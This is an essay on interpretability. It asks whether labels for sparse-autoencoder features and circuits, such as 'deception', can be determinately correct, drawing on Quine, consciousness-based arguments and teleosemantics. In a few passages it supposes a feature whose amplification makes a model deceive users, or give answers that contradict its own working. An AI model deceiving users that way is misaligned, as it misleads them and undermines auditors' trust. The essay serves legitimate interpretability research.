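# Content indeterminacy and the labelling of features and circuits in interpretability

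## How features and circuits get their labels, and what indeterminate content is

Interpretability research studies what happens inside neural networks. Researchers often isolate a component of a language model, observe which texts activate it and what changes when they alter it, and publish it under a short label such as "Arabic script" or "deception". Content indeterminacy is an older idea from the philosophy of mind. It holds that all the facts about an internal state, taken together, may fail to settle which of several things the state represents. If that is true of language models, some labels state what a component represents more precisely than the facts about the network determine.

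Indeterminate content raises two practical questions for safety researchers. The first is whether they can say "this feature represents deception" and mean it literally. The second arises in alignment audits, which are systematic investigations of whether a model has undesired objectives, including hidden ones. An auditor may face two labels that fit the same component equally well on all the data, and needs to know whether the choice between them matters. The answers to both questions depend on how components get their labels.

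### From activations to features

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position computes a probability for every possible next token. To do this, it passes the text through a stack of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. A neuron is one entry in this list, and the whole list is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension for each entry.

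Researchers can study a network one neuron at a time by looking for what the passages on which a neuron takes a high value have in common, but often they have nothing in common. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages that browsers send to web servers) and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores far more meaningful patterns than it has neurons by giving each pattern its own combination of neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, still classes superposition as a hypothesis and notes that polysemantic neurons can arise without it.

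Bricken and colleagues use a small calculation to show how training can give a neuron two unrelated triggers. Suppose a network has a single neuron that is either on or off, and the data contain four equally common patterns, A to D, that never occur together and that each call for a different next token. If the neuron comes on only for A, the network predicts perfectly after A and otherwise has to guess among three tokens. Its average loss, the penalty for poor predictions, is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron comes on for both A and B, the network always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training reduces the loss, so it favours the second arrangement.

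Directions in the space of activations may be a better unit than single neurons. Researchers call such a direction a feature when they treat it as carrying one meaning, and their standard tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that they train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a long list of feature strengths $f_1(x), f_2(x), \dots$, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum:

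$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $b$ is a constant offset. Training minimises, on average over a very large number of activation vectors,

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(x)|$$

The squared distance is the reconstruction term, which is small when the sum is close to the original vector. The other term is a sparsity penalty, and $\lambda$ sets how much reconstruction error to accept in exchange for fewer active features. The penalty applies to the total strength of the features rather than their number, because the number changes only in jumps and so gives training no useful gradient. The directions $d_i$ are normally constrained to length one, since training could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to match. Several newer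 designs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest strengths.

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer model with 512 neurons in the layer they studied. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features. One with 4,096 features contained a feature that they labelled "Arabic script". Arabic-script tokens make up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where it is strongly active. The neuron that tracks the feature most closely is active on a mix of non-English languages.

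The loss used to train an SAE doesn't measure meaning. The SAE produces directions and strengths, and someone labels the features afterwards by looking at where they are active. The number of features for a given subject depends on the size of the dictionary. For base64 (a way of writing binary data as text), the smallest dictionary had one feature, the dictionary of 4,096 had three, and larger ones had more.

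### How a feature gets its label

Another language model now usually writes the labels, a method called auto-interpretation. Dictionaries for large models contain millions of features, too many for people to judge by hand; Bricken and colleagues had one annotator rate 162 features and neurons. Bills and colleagues introduced auto-interpretation in 2023, when they had GPT-4 describe the neurons of the much older GPT-2. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open version for SAE features in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*.

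1. Run the model under study over a large sample of text, 10 million tokens in this case, and record where each feature is active and how strongly.
2. For each feature, pick 40 short passages on which it is active, highlight the active tokens and note their strengths.
3. Show the passages to a second language model, the explainer, and ask what they have in common. Its answer is the label.
4. Give the label to a scorer, again a language model, together with passages that the explainer never saw, and have it predict where the feature is active. The score measures how well it does.

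One feature in one study was active on phrases such as "will return to", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". The explainer labelled it "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change" and added that these words often indicate a return or reversal. Labelling a million features this way costs about $200.

The choice of passages in step 2 affects the label. If the explainer is given only the passages with the highest activations, it tends to write a specific label that misses much of what else the feature is active on. If it is given equal numbers of passages from every activation level, the label may be too vague to be useful. The same feature can therefore get two quite different labels without anyone having made a mistake.

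Step 4 has several versions. In the original, simulation scoring, the scorer predicts the feature's strength at every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual strengths. In detection, which is coarser, the scorer sorts whole passages by whether they activate the feature. In fuzzing, the scorer sees passages with certain tokens marked and judges whether the marks fall on the tokens that activate the feature. A label that gets the words right but the surrounding context wrong can do well on fuzzing and badly on detection, which is a reason to run both. Paulo and colleagues argue for classification tests like these because a typical SAE feature is inactive on more than 99.99% of text, so a label mostly has to be right about when the feature is off. Other researchers have added purity, which measures whether strong activations occur only on passages that fit the label.

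These scores are less reliable than their role in the field suggests. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) held the features fixed and varied things that should not affect the scores: the body of text, the random sample of passages drawn from it, the model that wrote the labels, and the wording of the labels. Together these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the design of the SAE did, on both models they tried and for all four scores. For simulation scores on the smaller model, the random sample alone accounted for 59% of the variance and SAE design for less than 7%. Average scores barely changed, which hides the problem. For every score except fuzzing, the ten best-scoring features in one sample overlapped with the ten best in the next at roughly the rate expected by chance. Fuzzing scores were unreliable even when the only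 change was a rewording of the same label. A score that changes when a label is paraphrased is little help in choosing between two labels that differ in meaning. The study did not test whether a repeatable score would measure understanding.

According to Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a label's consistently high scores establish an association: the description predicts when the feature is active on new text. They do not yet establish that the feature has any effect on what the model goes on to do, or that the feature stands for the thing named in the label.

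### Interventions and circuits

To find out what part a feature plays, researchers intervene by removing, replacing or amplifying an internal state and observing what the model then does. Bricken and colleagues set their Arabic-script feature to zero while the model processed Arabic text. The model got worse at predicting Arabic-script tokens and better at predicting a full stop, which Arabic shares with other scripts. When they gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the feature at its highest recorded value, the model continued with text that fitted the label. Amplifying or suppressing a feature while the model runs is called steering. The SAE had learned from activations alone, without any information about their effect on the output, so the match between what activates the feature and what the feature causes is additional evidence for the label.

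Some features are easier to describe by their effect on the output than by the texts that activate them. Paulo and colleagues report a feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation, although no simple description covers its activating texts. For such features they propose an intervention score. The model writes with and without the intervention, and a scorer receives both texts. The score is how much the altered text raises the probability the scorer assigns to the label. They compare interventions only at equal strength, because a strong enough one forces the model into a fixed output that is easy to describe.

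A claim about a feature concerns one unit, while a claim about a circuit also explains how several units work together. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a part of the network's computational graph, with components or features as its nodes and the flow of information between them as its edges. The best-known example, the induction circuit, consists of two attention heads (components that move information from one position in the text to another) that together let a model continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. Labelling a circuit therefore involves both describing each part and making a claim about what the parts jointly compute. One common kind of study tests whether the circuit on its own reproduces the model's performance on a chosen set of prompts, and more than one circuit can pass this test.

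### The state and its content

So far, "feature" has meant something inside the network, but in the literature it often means something that a text can be about. When a researcher writes that a model "has a Golden Gate Bridge feature", the word may refer to a direction in the model's activations or to the bridge itself. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, connect this ambiguity with a distinction that philosophers of mind routinely draw. A representation has a vehicle, the internal state that does the representing, and a content, the thing or condition that the state represents. The Arabic-script feature is a vehicle, a direction to which 27 neurons contribute appreciably. Its content, if the label is right, is a fact about the text.

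Some definitions of a feature include the concept it represents. Barez and colleagues define a feature "associated with a concept" as a structure whose activation predicts the presence or expression of that concept and is causally relevant to it, so a direction counts as a feature only once it has a concept attached. Joshi and colleagues call any subspace of the network's internal representations a feature and treat its meaning as a separate question. Their usage is safer here because it lets us hold the direction fixed and ask which of several contents it has.

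We can know everything about a vehicle, the internal state that carries content, and still not know what it represents. Williams and colleagues ask what makes a state represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. Theories of content differ on which facts settle this, such as what activates the state, what it brings about, or what the system learned from. The state might also represent an object, a property, or a whole proposition, such as that a house is on fire, and believing that proposition is very different from intending to make it true. A label of one or two words doesn't specify which facts determine the content, what kind of content it is, or whether the system believes or intends it.

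### Underdetermination and indeterminacy

If Bricken and colleagues had run only Arabic-language passages through the model, "text in the Arabic language" and "text in Arabic script" would have fitted the evidence for the Arabic-script feature equally well. These are rival labels: they differ in meaning but predict the same activations on every passage in the collection, so neither could outscore the other except by noise. A page of Farsi or Urdu separates them, since both languages use the Arabic script, and Bricken and colleagues did find the feature active on both. The script label would still have been the better one in the imagined case, but the collection would have lacked the passages to show it.

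Two labels for one feature can agree to three different extents:

- (a) On all observed inputs. The labels predict the same activations on every passage that anyone has so far run through the model.
- (b) On all possible inputs. They predict the same activations on every passage that the model could ever take in.
- (c) On all possible inputs and all interventions. They also predict the same outcome for every way of removing, replacing or amplifying the feature.

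If two labels agree only at level (a), the choice between them is underdetermined, meaning that the evidence gathered so far fits both, though further evidence could separate them. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up reveals no difference, but a magnet reveals the difference that was already there. In their terms, the two hypotheses about the filings belong to one equivalence class, a set of hypotheses that no available interaction can tell apart, and a new kind of interaction splits the class.

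Agreement at the higher levels can be illustrated by comparing the label "letters of the Arabic script" with a different rival, "the character codes that Unicode assigns to those letters". Unicode is the standard that gives every written character a number. No passage can distinguish these two labels, because text reaches the model only in encoded form and every Arabic letter comes with its code. The labels therefore agree at level (b). An intervention might still distinguish them. In a large model, a researcher could amplify the feature and ask the model about the passage it is given. If its answers about alphabets and languages changed while its answers about bytes and encodings stayed the same, the label about letters would be better supported. The one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues does not allow this test. Amplifying the feature there makes Arabic letters more probable in the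 output, which is the same event as making their codes more probable. If no possible intervention supported one label over the other, the two would agree at level (c).

Only rivals that survive level (c) are candidates for content indeterminacy, in which no fact, observed or unobserved, settles which of several contents a state has. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine, whom Joshi and colleagues cite on the limits of interpreting behaviour, made a claim this strong about translation between human languages. He claimed that incompatible translations would fit even the complete evidence, and that no further fact would make one of them right. For features, the surviving rivals are only candidates, because the facts may go beyond inputs and interventions. They also include how training produced the feature, which on some theories determines its content.

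The phrase "agree on every observed activation" describes level (a), because it covers only the passages somebody has run, which can be a small sample. In one dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that about 15% of the features were never active in their 10 million tokens, and that 30% were active no more than 200 times. Labels that agree on a few dozen passages may disagree on the next one. So a pair of rival labels in an audit may well be like the Arabic-language and Arabic-script pair, where there is a right answer that nobody has yet looked for. Showing that the pair is instead like the letters-and-codes case requires an argument.

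There are three competing views about what this means for the labels. The first is that features have no determinate content, so no label is ever the only correct one. The second is that the way a network uses a feature, together with the training that produced it, determines what the feature represents, even when activations alone do not. The third is that some indeterminacy is real but harmless, because the labels it allows differ only in ways that don't matter for predicting or controlling the model.

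## The case that features have no determinate content

Suppose researchers find a feature that is active wherever someone in a text deceives someone else, and amplifying it makes the model deceive its users. Suppose they have also ruled out every rival label that a test could rule out, such as "fiction about liars" or "words of accusation". If features have no determinate content, "deception" is still too definite a label, because other labels would fit everything the feature does and could do, and no fact about the network would make "deception" the correct one.

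Such labels are easy to construct. An act of deception takes time and so has stages, which means that any passage containing an act of deception also contains a stage of one. "Deception" and "a stage of an act of deception" therefore predict the same activations on every possible passage. Interventions can't separate them either, because a model that starts to deceive its user also starts to go through the stages of deceiving. Another rival label is "deception in texts up to the maximum length the model can take in, and rhyme in longer ones". No longer text will reach the feature unless the model is changed, so nothing can count against this label.

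Researchers wouldn't publish labels as contrived as these, because they prefer simpler ones. Defenders of the view ask what fact about the network, rather than about the researchers, makes that preference correct.

### Quine's argument from translation

Rivals of this kind come from Quine's *Word and Object* (1960). Quine imagines a linguist translating a language that has no known relatives and no interpreters. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist can rule out "white" or "animal" by checking whether speakers agree to the word on other occasions. But whenever a rabbit is present, so are undetached rabbit parts (such as an ear still on the animal) and a rabbit stage (a brief slice of the rabbit's life). Pointing at one means pointing at all of them, and speakers will agree to "gavagai" on the same occasions whichever it means.

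One rabbit has many parts and stages, so the linguist might try to find out which of these "gavagai" refers to by asking how many gavagai there are, or whether this gavagai is the same as the one before. But asking this requires the local words for "one" and "same", which the linguist also has to translate. If the expression translated as "is the same as" could instead mean "belongs with", a speaker who says yes may still be talking about parts. Quine concluded that whole translation manuals could differ systematically in this way and still fit everything speakers are disposed to say.

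Rabbits coincide with their parts and stages regardless of language. In *Attention, Gestalt Principles, and the Determinacy of Perceptual Content*, White uses this to raise a problem for any theory on which a mental state represents whatever causes it. Rabbits, rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts affect our senses in exactly the same way, so causes alone can't make a state represent one of them rather than the others. The same problem arises for a feature whose label is based on the passages that activate it.

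Quine claimed that even the complete evidence leaves meaning indeterminate. Interpretability researchers therefore don't answer him by reading every weight and activation in a model, though his linguist has only speech and behaviour to go on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) illustrates the claim with a Martian who knows every physical fact about Earth and still can't tell whether we think about rabbits or undetached rabbit parts. Researchers who study a language model are closer to the Martian's position than anyone who studies a brain.

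Other parts of the argument do need a speaker. A feature doesn't agree or disagree with anything, and a single feature has no words for "one" and "same" that a sceptic would have to reinterpret. This seems to make the sceptic's job easier, but it also makes the result less alarming. Quine's target was "gavagai" as a term that refers to things of some kind. He thought the evidence more or less settled when speakers would assent to "Gavagai!" as a one-word sentence, meaning roughly "there's a rabbit here". A single feature is more like the one-word sentence than the term. If the label "deception" means only that deception is going on in the passage, much of the indeterminacy Quine described does not arise. It does arise when researchers label a circuit, because they then make claims about how features combine, and a sceptic can change all the labels in a coordinated way, much as Quine's rival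 manual retranslates a whole language.

Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, applies the gavagai argument directly to neural networks. His example is an image classifier that used snow to identify wolves, because every wolf in its training photographs stood in snow. This case is weaker than Quine's because it illustrates underdetermination rather than content indeterminacy. A photograph of a wolf on grass, or of snow without a wolf, would show whether the classifier responds to wolves or to snow.

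### The argument from consciousness

Quine's conclusion covers people as well as machines, and most philosophers reject it, because it seems plain to them that they think about rabbits and not about rabbit stages. Some of them nevertheless accept his reasoning about physical facts. Together the two commitments lead to an argument that separates conscious minds from everything else:

1. The physical and causal facts about a system leave open which of several contents its states have.
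2. Some thoughts have determinate content all the same.
3. So something other than those facts fixes the content of these thoughts, and the only candidate is conscious experience.
4. So a system without conscious experience has no states with determinate content.

Besides the rabbit, the usual support for the first premise is Saul Kripke's example of "quus", an operation that gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57, and gives 5 otherwise. What makes it true that someone means plus by "plus", rather than quus? Most people have added larger numbers, which may seem to settle the question, so Pautz, in *Does Phenomenology Ground Mental Content?*, uses operations that differ from addition only for numbers too large for us to compute. People's dispositions are finite and fit all of these operations equally well. The label about deception in short texts and rhyme in long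 ones works in the same way.

John Searle reached a similar conclusion from what he called aspectual shape, the way a mental state presents its object. Someone can think of Venus as the evening star without thinking of it as the morning star. Kriegel (2003), in *Is Intentionality Dependent upon Consciousness?*, reconstructs Searle's reasoning as follows. An unconscious belief is only a brain state, and nothing about the neurons makes it a belief about the evening star rather than the morning star. It can have an aspectual shape only because it would have that shape if it became conscious. A state that could never become conscious therefore has no aspectual shape, and so is not genuinely about anything. Searle's example is less persuasive for language models than for brains, because a feature may well be active on texts that say "evening star" and inactive on texts that say "morning star",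 but the argument is as strong as before for rabbits and rabbit stages.

Horgan and Tienson (2002) appeal to introspection to support the idea that experience can fix content where physical facts cannot. They claim that thinking that rabbits have tails feels different from thinking that collections of undetached rabbit parts have "tail-subsets". A sceptic may reply that the difference lies only in the words we hear in our heads. Horgan and Tienson answer that many conscious thoughts involve no words, as when someone in a workshop reaches for a tool in a cabinet while talking about something else. They add that the same words can come with different experiences. For example, hearing "Visiting relatives can be boring" feels different depending on whether we take the relatives to be guests or hosts. Graham, Horgan and Tienson later based the argument about determinacy on this supposed experience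 of thinking, which philosophers call cognitive phenomenology and distinguish from sensations, images and inner speech.

### What follows for a system without experience

Philosophers and scientists dispute whether any AI system has experiences, and the argument doesn't settle that. If a model has no experiences, its features have no determinate content. If it did have experiences, researchers would still have to show that a particular feature contributed to them.

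Two proposals about how unconscious human beliefs get their content can't support feature labels if the system has no conscious states and can't have any. Pitt (2024), in *The Quality of Thought*, discusses both among the options that Horgan and Graham considered. On Searle's proposal, an unconscious state takes its content from the conscious state it could become. On the other, unconscious states belong to a network that also includes conscious ones, and any interpretation of the unconscious states has to fit the conscious ones. Horgan and Graham's remaining option is "as-if" content, which means that we treat the state as though its content were determinate because that helps us explain behaviour. Pitt replies that as-if content is no more content than as-if colour is colour.

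Kriegel's later work, which Pitt also discusses, leaves more room for features to have determinate content. On this view, an unconscious state has whatever content an ideal interpreter would assign to it to explain and predict behaviour, as long as the interpretation can be traced back to someone conscious. The interpreted system need not be conscious, so a well-chosen label might be literally true of a feature in a system without any experience. But Pitt objects that a state can have many possible interpretations, perhaps infinitely many. Its content is then either an enormous disjunction or unsettled, so the problem of rival labels returns.

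### Objections to the argument

Pautz is a useful critic of the argument because he shares much of the outlook behind it. He thinks that attempts to explain content through causal relations to the world have stagnated, and that experience grounds content in some way. But he finds the argument weak at several points.

Graham, Horgan and Tienson claim that physical facts leave content open, but they give no reason why every physical theory of content must fail, and they don't refute the existing theories one by one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that physical facts may only seem unable to fix content because we don't yet understand how they do it. This is the argument's most important gap for interpretability, because a theory that appealed to how a network uses a feature and how training shaped it could show that physical facts do fix the feature's content. White expects such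 theories to fail for the same reason as simple causal ones, because whatever process selected a state for detecting rabbits also selected it for detecting rabbit parts.

The step to experience is also too quick. Pautz points out that one could follow the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano and treat aboutness as basic, reducible neither to physical facts nor to experience. Thoughts would then have determinate content without cognitive phenomenology. The same could hold for features, although this would not give researchers a way to find out what that content is.

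Horgan and Graham regard it as obvious that our thoughts are determinate. Pautz asks us to imagine people who share our behaviour, brains and all our sensory experiences, but lack the special experience of thinking. On Horgan and Graham's account, these people's thoughts are far less determinate than ours. Yet they would insist just as firmly that their thoughts are determinate, and they would be wrong. So our own insistence is poor evidence that our thoughts are determinate. Without the premise that some thoughts are determinate, we are left with Quine's position, on which the content of features is no less determinate than that of thoughts. "This feature represents deception" would then be no less determinate than "my colleague believes that someone deceived her".

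Pautz's deeper objection is that the experience of thinking could not fix content even if it existed. In one example, a baby has, for a few seconds, exactly the experience that adults supposedly have when they think that two plus two equals four, but is otherwise unchanged. The baby can't count and has no concept of addition, so it doesn't think that two plus two equals four. In another, Charlie has the experience that supposedly goes with believing that there is a picture on the wall behind him, but the words in his head are about a clock, he is disposed to imagine a clock, and he turns to look at the wall when someone asks him the time. Charlie doesn't believe that there is a picture there. In both cases, the person's abilities and dispositions, together with ordinary sensory experience, determine what the person thinks.

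A defender could reply that such cases are impossible because the experience of thinking can't occur without the right abilities. Pautz answers that if the experience is identical with some functional property, such as a pattern of causes and effects, then this is an ordinary physical theory of content, and calling the property an experience doesn't help rule out quus. If the experience is not identical with any physical or functional property, then brute laws, which have no further explanation, have to connect brain states with thoughts about plus rather than quus. Kriegel makes a similar argument against Searle. Either a subtle natural relation gives a conscious thought its aspectual shape, in which case an unconscious state could stand in the same relation, or something outside nature does.

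These objections give less support than they may seem to for the view that features have determinate content. On Pautz's own theory, which adapts David Lewis's, people have the beliefs and desires assigned by the best interpretation of them, which is the one that makes their behaviour largely rational and their beliefs reasonable given their evidence. Someone who reaches for a round object could in principle want a saucer of mud and believe that the object is one, but that belief would be unreasonable for a person who sees something round. The same standard favours interpreting people as meaning plus rather than quus, without appeal to any special experience of thinking. But the standard depends on evidence, and for Pautz a person's evidence depends on sensory experience, which he takes to be the source of all determinate content. So he rejects the argument's account of how experience fixes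 content but still accepts that a system without experience has no determinate content.

### White's attempt to say how experience fixes content

White sympathises with the argument but complains that its defenders' claims to have explained determinacy have been "largely programmatic". Galen Strawson asked how experience can make content determinate and answered that it just can. White tries to supply a mechanism for perception, using attention (in the psychologist's sense, not a language model's attention heads) and the Gestalt principles, which describe how the visual system groups what we see.

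White's account starts with perceptual grouping. We see a rabbit's parts as one bounded thing because the rabbit has a continuous outline, and as one thing that lasts through time, rather than a series of stages, because the parts move together. Attention then selects the grouped object and binds its colour, shape and position into a single percept. White cites experiments in which people wrongly combined features of different items, such as the colour of one with the shape of another. They did this less often when the items belonged to different perceptual groups, which suggests that grouping marks out the objects available to attention.

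This explains more than Strawson's answer, but a computer program can also group things by outline and movement. If the grouping makes a percept represent a rabbit rather than rabbit parts, the experience may be a by-product. White considers this objection and replies that our main reason for ascribing one content rather than another is how things look to us. His example is the Kanizsa figure, three notched black discs in which people see a white triangle. How the figure looks is good evidence of what the perception represents, but it doesn't follow that the look fixes the content, and White admits that he can't conclusively rule out the alternative. His account also covers only perception. He leaves its extension to thought for later work, so it doesn't yet apply to concepts such as deception, which have no outline to group by.

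### Unconscious vision

The argument may also prove too much, because vision scientists routinely ascribe content to brain states that nobody experiences. People with blindsight, who have damage to the primary visual cortex, report seeing nothing in part of their visual field. Yet when researchers make them guess whether a line there is vertical or horizontal, they reliably guess right. The natural explanation is that something in the brain represents the line's orientation. If content requires experience, this explanation is as suspect as "this feature represents deception", and so is much of vision science, despite its success.

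White answers that the content of the blindsighted person's brain state is borrowed. In people with normal sight, the same state helps to produce a conscious perception of a horizontal line, and we describe the state by reference to that perception. This answer works for vision science but not for a model that has no experience, because the model's features never help to produce a conscious perception. Pitt considers the bolder possibility that blindsight involves experiential qualities the person is not conscious of. He finds the evidence suggestive but not conclusive. If this were right, it would be much harder to establish that a system has no experience of the relevant kind.

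Kriegel describes a way to accept the consequence while giving up less. A fish detects an approaching whale and flees. There may be no fact about whether its brain state carries the information that a whale is coming or that undetached whale parts are coming, but the state still explains why the fish fled. Much of vision science could remain intact despite this indeterminacy, since an experiment on how people detect horizontal lines doesn't depend on whether a neuron represents a line or a stage of a line. The objection doesn't refute the argument, but it makes the conclusion less damaging. If explanations in vision science can do without fully determinate content, explanations in interpretability may be able to as well.

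### What interpretability would lose and keep

If the view is right, "this feature represents deception" is not literally true when it means that the feature represents deception rather than something else that coincides with deception in every possible case. When several labels fit every input and intervention, researchers could no longer present one as the only correct label. They would also have to be careful about inferring what a model believes or intends from a label. On Pitt's strict version, a state without experience has no content that anyone could think or judge, so a feature in a system without experience could not be part of a belief about deception.

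Ordinary tests can still help us choose between labels, whatever the truth about consciousness. For example, if the feature is active on a news report of a fraud, that is evidence for the label "deception" over "fiction about liars".

The feature's causes and effects also stay the same. The same passages activate it, and amplifying it changes the model's output in the same way. Pitt even holds that unconscious states can explain rational behaviour without having any content. Suppose an auditor reports that a feature is active when a model gives users answers that contradict its own written working, and that suppressing the feature makes such answers rarer. The report doesn't include any claim about what the feature represents, so neither Quine's argument nor the argument from consciousness counts against it.

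## The case that use and training history fix what a feature represents

Many philosophers of mind think that some physical facts settle what a state represents, whereas the argument from consciousness assumes that none could. The candidates are the information a state carries, the way the rest of the system uses that information, and the history that explains why the system uses it that way. These facts rule out many labels, including some that no test on inputs could rule out, but they may still leave a few possible labels for a feature such as "deception".

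### Harding's criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept and turns them into tests for language models. She splits a model at one layer. The part below turns the input into activations, and the part above turns the activations into an output. The activations represent a property of the input, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, if they meet three criteria:

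- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the part above uses that information to perform the model's task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations can get the property wrong for a particular input.

Harding regards these as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than as a complete theory.

To test whether activations carry information about a property, a researcher trains a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the activations, and checks it on inputs it wasn't trained on. Activations preserve most of the information in the input, so a powerful enough probe can recover almost any property, whether or not the model uses it.

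The test for use is therefore more demanding. The researcher has to reduce the information about the property, leave all other information unchanged, and see whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If the activations represent whether the subject is singular or plural, removing that information should bring the two verbs to about 50% each. If the model instead switches to "was" 99% of the time and "were" 1%, its predictions may be worse, but it still gets the number right, so the intervention has damaged something else.

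Testing for misrepresentation requires an example where the model fails. Suppose a model wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it misrepresents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher shifts the activations towards "noun", again leaving everything else unchanged. If the suspicion is right, the model should now assign a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical.

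This criterion excludes the simplest theory of content, on which a state represents whatever activates it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who sees a crumpled newspaper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. If the person's "cat" state represented whatever caused it, it would represent cats or crumpled newspapers, and the person would have made no mistake. Likewise, a "deception" feature that is active on an honest passage can misrepresent that passage only if something other than the inputs that activate the feature determines what it represents.

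### Why one erasure method can't separate rival contents

All of this depends on changing the information about one property without disturbing the rest. Harding argues that a standard method, iterative null space projection, doesn't do this. The method trains a linear probe for the property, deletes the component the probe reads from the activations, trains a new probe on what is left, and repeats until it converges. If Harding is right, a drop in the model's performance afterwards doesn't show that the model was using the property.

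A little algebra shows what goes wrong. In the simplest case the probe reads a single direction $u$ of length one, and deleting it turns an activation vector $h$ into $h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u$. Now take a probe for some other property, which reads a direction $v$. After the deletion its reading is

$$v \cdot h' = v \cdot h - (u \cdot h)(u \cdot v)$$

This equals the old reading only if $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular or $u \cdot h$ is zero. A layer with $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, so if the model encodes more than $d$ properties, some of their directions must overlap. Suppose a researcher deletes the direction for "someone deceives someone" and the model gets worse at predicting text. If the direction for "words of deceit" overlaps with it, the researcher has weakened both, and the result fits either label. Williams and colleagues have this problem in mind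 when they cite Harding as showing that the method can't tell a hypothesised content from a confounding one.

Harding also objects that the method removes as much information as it can, when a smaller change would be enough for her test and would do less damage to other properties. Her other objection is that the method considers only linear probes, so a non-linear probe can still recover the property afterwards. She suggests changing the activations in small steps, with a penalty for any step that alters the outputs of probes for other properties. Researchers can also restrict the test to inputs that have one of the two properties but not the other.

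These remedies help only if researchers can separate the properties. Harding accepts that if two properties are correlated in the training data and every intervention on one also affects the other, it may be "genuinely indeterminate" which of them the activations represent. She also says her criteria do little by themselves to make content determinate. They take the model's task as given, and how we describe the task affects what counts as a mistake.

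### Training in the place of natural selection

Teleological theories of content, or teleosemantics, try to get the standard of correctness from history instead. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, sets out a basic version. It relies on the idea of a teleological norm, which is a requirement that comes from past success. Hearts are supposed to pump blood because past hearts pumped blood, and this helps explain why there are still hearts. A state R then has the content p if and only if:

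1. R is subject to a teleological norm that requires it to occur only if p.
2. The norm is such that every state in R's family has its own distinct condition to meet.

The second clause excludes background conditions from the content. A frog's visual states have only ever helped frogs when oxygen was present, but this is equally true of all those states, so none of them represents oxygen.

Features have no offspring, so the theory must be adjusted to apply to them. Training repeatedly changes the weights of a single network in whatever way lowers the loss. Bergman notes that some versions of teleosemantics count learning as a kind of selection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Justin Garson has argued for a looser notion of selection on which it is enough that some things persist and others don't, even if nothing copies itself. This notion describes training fairly well.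 On the adapted definition, a feature represents p if training kept the weights that produce and read the feature because activating it when p was true lowered the loss, and if each of the other features has its own distinct condition.

This deals with the contrived label on which the feature represents deception in short texts and rhyme in texts too long for the model. No text that long appeared in training, so the feature's response to rhyme in such texts never lowered the loss. A sceptic can reply that the condition "deception in a short text or rhyme in an overlong one" was still met every time the feature helped. Bergman follows the philosopher Ruth Millikan in answering that the condition has to explain the past success, and the half about rhyme explains none of it. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, adds that the problem of telling natural properties from gerrymandered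 ones arises throughout philosophy, so it is unfair to hold it against theories of content in particular.

"A stage of an act of deception" is harder to rule out as the feature's content, because White's objection about selection and rabbit parts also applies to it, and there is no answer to that objection within basic teleosemantics.

The theory also implies that two networks with identical weights could represent different things, if training arrived at those weights for different reasons. Teleosemanticists accept the corresponding claim about people, but interpretability researchers may not like it for models. An auditor who had a model's weights but no record of its training would lack some of the facts that determine what its features represent.

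Even with a full record of training, someone has to decide which part of the history counts. Harding points out that developers train a language model in several phases with different objectives, first to predict text and then to do well on other tasks. Suppose the first phase kept a feature because it helped to predict stories about liars, and a later phase kept it because it helped to produce false answers that raters liked. Biologists face the same choice with penguins, whose ancestors used their forelimbs to fly. Some philosophers hold that only recent selection determines function, so flippers are for swimming. On that view, the feature's content could have changed between phases while its direction stayed the same.

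Appealing to training history raises a further difficulty, because training acted on the model's weights, whereas the features come from a sparse autoencoder trained later. It is unclear whether training selected for the single base64 feature in a small dictionary or the three in a larger one. Williams and colleagues doubt that networks have a single correct decomposition, and they would judge each decomposition by how well it supports explanation, prediction and intervention. If they are right, there may be grounds for attributing the same training history to several overlapping sets of features.

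### The frog

The standard example in this literature is the frog *Rana pipiens*. When a small dark object moves across the frog's visual field, an internal state becomes active and the frog shoots out its tongue. In the frog's natural environment the object is often a fly, so the frog gets food.

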